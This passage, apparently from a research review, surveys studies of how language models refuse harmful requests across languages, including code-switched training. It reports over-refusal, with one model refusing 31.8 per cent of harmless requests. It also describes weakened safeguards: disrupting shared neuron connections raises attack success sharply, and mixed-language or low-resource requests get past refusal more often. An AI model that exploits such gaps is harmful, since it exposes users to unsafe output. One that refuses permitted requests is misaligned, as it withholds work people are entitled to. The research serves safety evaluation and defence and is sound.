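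LASA suggests that shared representations can extend refusal to a language that never appears in the safety data, if the model learns to use them. This also fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that models often detect harm without acting on it. The approach still depends on the model's proficiency in the language. Across Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier was more accurate on Swahili requests in models with better Swahili exam scores.

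*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the shared mechanism at a finer scale, in the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers that are active when a model refuses. It compared these connections in English and nine other languages. Before any intervention, models were safer in languages that shared more of the connections with English. In Qwen3 8B, disrupting the shared connections raised the attack success rate from 32.5 to 91.7 per cent, while disrupting the same number of random ones made no difference.

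The shared connections clearly matter, but it is harder to say how much of refusal they account for. Disrupting all the safety connections Miao and colleagues had found for each language, including the shared ones, did less damage than disrupting the shared ones alone, raising the rate to 82.7 per cent. The connections must interact in ways that cannot be seen by counting overlaps.

### Refusing too much, and seeing the language

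A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing almost anything. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built harmful and harmless requests from the same sentence templates, so that each pair differs mainly in a few words. On one set of requests translated into many languages, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both gave unsafe answers to 0.4 per cent of the harmful ones, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8 per cent of the harmless ones and Qwen3.5 refused 3.5 per cent. The true refusal rates for harmless requests may be lower, because human raters agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels.

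Neuwinger and colleagues also trained on such pairs. Adding them to the safety data made models more resistant to attacks in several languages and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The training included no loss to bring the languages' representations together, so examples in a language can improve refusal in that language without deliberate alignment.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 European languages. It introduces a safety dataset, RefusEU, and compares training on different combinations of languages. According to the project page from NASK, a Polish research institute, English-only training left clearly higher attack success rates in languages with less data, especially in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A balanced mixture of all 12 languages gave the lowest average attack success rate. Some of the benefit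 may come from extra data, though, because training sets with more languages also had more examples. The English set had 2,889, and a six-language set had six times as many (17,334).

### Code-switched training and refusal

No published study appears to have measured code-switched training, cross-lingual alignment and refusal together. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, warns that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the requests mix languages. It recommends including mixed examples in safety training but doesn't test whether this helps with requests in a single language.

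The closest evidence comes from SDRRL, a comparison method in the study by Bu and colleagues. SDRRL trains a model on its own English responses and their translations, pairing English and translated requests and responses at random. It also adds several other components, including code-switched text. In Qwen, SDRRL raised the similarity between languages unevenly, and safe responses in Swahili rose from 6.1 to 64.4 per cent. But safe responses in English fell from 93.3 to 57.2 per cent, and accuracy on English exam questions fell from 76.4 to 31.6 per cent. Bu and colleagues didn't test SDRRL without code-switched text, so none of these changes can be attributed to code-switching.

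Each of these studies covers only part of the link between code-switched training and refusal. Rooryck and colleagues found that training on fluent code-switched text aligned English and Chinese, but their models were too small and too lightly trained to refuse anything. Wang and colleagues found that larger chat models use a similar refusal direction in many languages. Bu and colleagues made responses safer with a loss that raises similarity between languages, but code-switching changes a model in other ways and may not affect the refusal component.

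Even if code-switched safety training improved refusal in Swahili, better cross-lingual alignment might not be the reason. For example, the training data might contain harmful English requests with some words replaced by Swahili ones, each paired with a refusal. The model could learn to treat those Swahili words as signs of harm without its representations of Swahili and English sentences becoming more similar. If Swahili appeared only in harmful requests, the model could learn to refuse Swahili in general, and it would still score well on a test that contained only harmful requests.

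An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping Swahili out of the safety data. Researchers would train one copy of a model on harmless English and Swahili documents and another on code-switched versions of the same documents, then give both the same English safety training. If the second copy refused more harmful Swahili requests than the first but no more harmless ones, exposure to Swahili in safety data couldn't be the cause. Measuring retrieval and the refusal component in both copies would show whether closer representations came with a stronger signal to refuse. Researchers could also compare code-switched safety examples with the same examples translated entirely into Swahili to test whether mixing languages in the safety data adds anything.
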